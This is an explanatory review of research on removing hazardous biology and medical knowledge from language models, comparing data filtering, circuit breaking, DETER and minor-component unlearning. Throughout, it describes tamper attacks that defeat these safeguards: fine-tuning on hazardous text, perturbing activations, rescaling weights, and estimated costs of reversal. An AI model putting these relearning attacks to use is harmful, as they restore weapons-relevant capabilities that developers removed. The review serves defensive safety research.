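Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so the researchers had to revise the benchmark before it could measure the effect. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology documents. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left their biology scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result is better evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden, because fine-tuning on the same kind of text had returned Zephyr models to their original scores after unlearning.

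### Circuit breaking, with and without LAT

The post-training safeguards in this comparison were circuit breaking alone and circuit breaking with LAT. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to keep activations unchanged on benign text and to make them perpendicular to the original activations on unwanted text. For example, if an original activation were $(3, 4)$, the new one could be $(4, -3)$, because $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$. Later layers that relied on the original direction would then receive no signal along it. In the version with LAT, an attacker also perturbed the activations at six layers, taking four optimization steps for each training step.

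This objective doesn't require removing the knowledge from the weights, and the knowledge evidently remained. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking, even with LAT added.

Perturbing activations gave a different ranking. Circuit breaking with LAT resisted these attacks better than filtering on four-choice questions, but filtering did better when the model had to rate each answer separately. A perturbation can't reveal facts that a model never learned, so the successful attacks on filtered models probably improved their guessing, as the researchers also suspect. Resistance to perturbed activations, which LAT trains for, is therefore a poor guide to how much a model knows.

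Unlike circuit breaking, filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but could find them in the abstracts, so they answered well. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

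### What absence costs to undo

Ten thousand steps is far more than the few dozen that undo most unlearning, but it isn't expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable training data. The data may be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

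Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids much as other language models predict words. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. In larger models, filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more, and restoring that performance cost more. Yet fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80, using less than half a percent of its pretraining computation by a standard estimate. What the model had learned from other proteins must have made the viral ones much easier to learn.

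Filtering training data more precisely leaves less of a capability behind. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their 1.8-billion-parameter model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. To match the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU.

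The RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. This difference suggests that fine-tuning was undoing a block in the RMU model but teaching the filtered models the material.

Rathi and Radford also found that linear probes on filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from others nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered model. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. These models may only be separating unfamiliar from familiar text, which takes no medical knowledge.

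### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no instruction about how to behave on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added one by training the model, throughout pretraining, to predict medical text badly. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, and kept the top quarter of what they had removed as negative examples. Simplified to plain gradient descent, the two kinds of step are

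$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{kept}}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{medical}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of suppression. The model takes one step of the second kind after every 50 of the first. Usually $c$ was 5, but it was 3 for the largest model.

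To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted the tokens it needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. They used whichever learning rate worked fastest for the attacker.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
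| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

*Millions of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model, from Glarou and Jaggi.*

DETER's advantage grew quickly with model size, while RMU's barely changed. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and every method eventually failed. Each setting also had only one pretraining run. The token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts.

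A higher starting loss doesn't explain DETER's advantage. At the largest size, the RMU model was worse than the DETER model at medical questions before fine-tuning, yet it needed only a fourteenth as many tokens to catch up. DETER normally keeps separate running statistics about past gradients for pretraining and suppression in its optimizer. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two share statistics in their smallest model, medical loss rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5, but the model was no harder to retrain. Nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of retraining.

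It is unclear whether DETER leaves less knowledge in the weights or makes the knowledge harder to learn. It may erase medical knowledge that the model picked up from the remaining text. But it also trains the model to predict badly on documents that the filtered model never sees, so the weights may carry more information about those documents. Kaleem's unlearned models carried information in this way, by giving the true answers suspiciously low probabilities. DETER could therefore score worse on the mutual-information criterion than filtering does, and still take 20 times as much training to undo. Glarou and Jaggi leave the explanation to future work.

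### Unlearning in the minor components

Pretraining again isn't an option for a developer who already has a finished model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tries to make ordinary unlearning last longer. Its diagnosis is that relearning easily reverses shifts along the dominant components, the directions in which activations vary most, so the remedy is to hide these directions from the unlearning objective. Before computing the loss, the method replaces each activation $h$ with

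$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (v_k^\top h)\, v_k$$

where $v_0$ points along the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the dominant components. What remains lies in the minor components, so the pressure to change falls mainly there.

The researchers combined this projection with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers towards right angles with their original values. They also tested the projection alongside CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. They then attacked the models using Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others.

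| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| RMU + projection | 28.0% | 48.7% | 58% |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 55% |
| RMU + CIR + projection | 32.2% | 39.5% | 23% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% |
| MLP Breaking + projection | 29.1% | 57.5% | 81% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + projection | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

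*Accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions, from Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks. The original model scored 64.0%. Recovery fractions are calculated from the unrounded scores' published values.*

The projection barely helped by itself. It helped more with CIR, and the best combination scored close to chance. Most of that gain came from CIR, but the results still support the diagnosis, because CIR applies a similar idea to gradients and removing the same number of random directions didn't help. The exact gain is less certain. With MLP Breaking and CIR, projecting out two directions instead of eight raised the score after relearning from 26.4% to 36.7%, which is worse than with no projection.

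A score near chance would normally suggest removal. Here the method's own theory suggests something else, because it predicts that shifts along minor components come back slowly. The knowledge could still be in the weights, in a place that ordinary training takes a long time to reach. (The paper also argues that even unlimited training might not restore these shifts, since the gradients along minor components tend to cancel out across examples.)

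The theory suggests that LAT gives little protection against relearning. The update to a weight matrix depends on the activations entering the matrix, so the update acts mostly along directions in which those activations are large. Because LAT's perturbation is bounded, most of the resulting changes should still follow the dominant components. Relearning would then reverse them about as quickly as it reverses ordinary unlearning. This fits the WMDP results in which models gained about as many points with LAT as without it. LAT might do better if its attacker worked mainly in the minor components, or if the defence loss used the same projection. One could check this by measuring how far LAT shifts activations along each component and how much of each shift survives relearning.

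### Nothing to recover, or harder to train

A model can relearn slowly because its weights hold nothing useful or because something impedes training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these causes are distinct, using a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. The model outputs $abx$ and has to learn to output $x$, which is either 1 or −1. If $a$ starts at 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about $x$, whatever the value of $b$, but how fast the model learns depends on $b$. With $b = 1$, one gradient step of size 1 on the squared error gives the right answer. With $b = 0.1$, the first step gets only 1% of the way. With $b = 0$, the model never learns, because both gradients are zero.

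Some defences aim only to impede training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, enlarge some of a model's weights and add layers that cancel the effect. The model keeps its knowledge and its outputs stay the same, but fine-tuning breaks it unless the learning rate is too low to teach it anything. The paper also proves that an attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training by making the model larger.

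Resistance of this kind often depends on details of the attack. In the same paper, a model defended with TAR, a method that trains models to withstand fine-tuning, reached only 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. At a rate 30 times higher, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. The RMU and circuit-breaking models each took about 23 steps at that rate, and the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* took 126. These counts partly reflect new learning, since even an untouched Llama model needed ten steps to pass 60%, and the filtered model's unfiltered counterpart started at only about 50%.

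Filtering's measured advantage can also depend on how a model's weights are scaled. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled some weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing the function each model computed. After a short fine-tuning run, the rescaled filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions it had trained on, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

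Their suggestion that filtering may provide little or no resistance once one allows for this goes too far. On questions kept out of training, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0%, and the unfiltered model hadn't had a rescaling chosen to speed up its learning. With three runs per model, the remaining gap is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to think that the missing biology was in the filtered model's weights all along.

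One check that can help distinguish missing knowledge from resistance to training is to give the same training to a control model that never learned the subject. Removing knowledge can make a model learn as slowly as this control, but doesn't explain why it would be slower. In one of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' experiments, a small language model took about 252 steps to relearn a task after unlearning, while a control that had never trained on the task took about 75. In a single run, rescaling then cut the unlearned model's relearning time from 280 steps to 25, so most of its apparent forgetting was resistance to training.

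Deeb and Roger's split between training facts and test facts gives another check. If a model quickly learns the training facts but the test facts don't return, the test facts are probably absent, or each is hidden separately. If the model has trouble learning even the training facts, something is interfering with training. Teaching it an unrelated subject would show whether the interference is general. DETER and the minor-components method both need tests like these.

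Researchers can also look for the knowledge without training the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that this often works against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, which means the harmful knowledge was still there.
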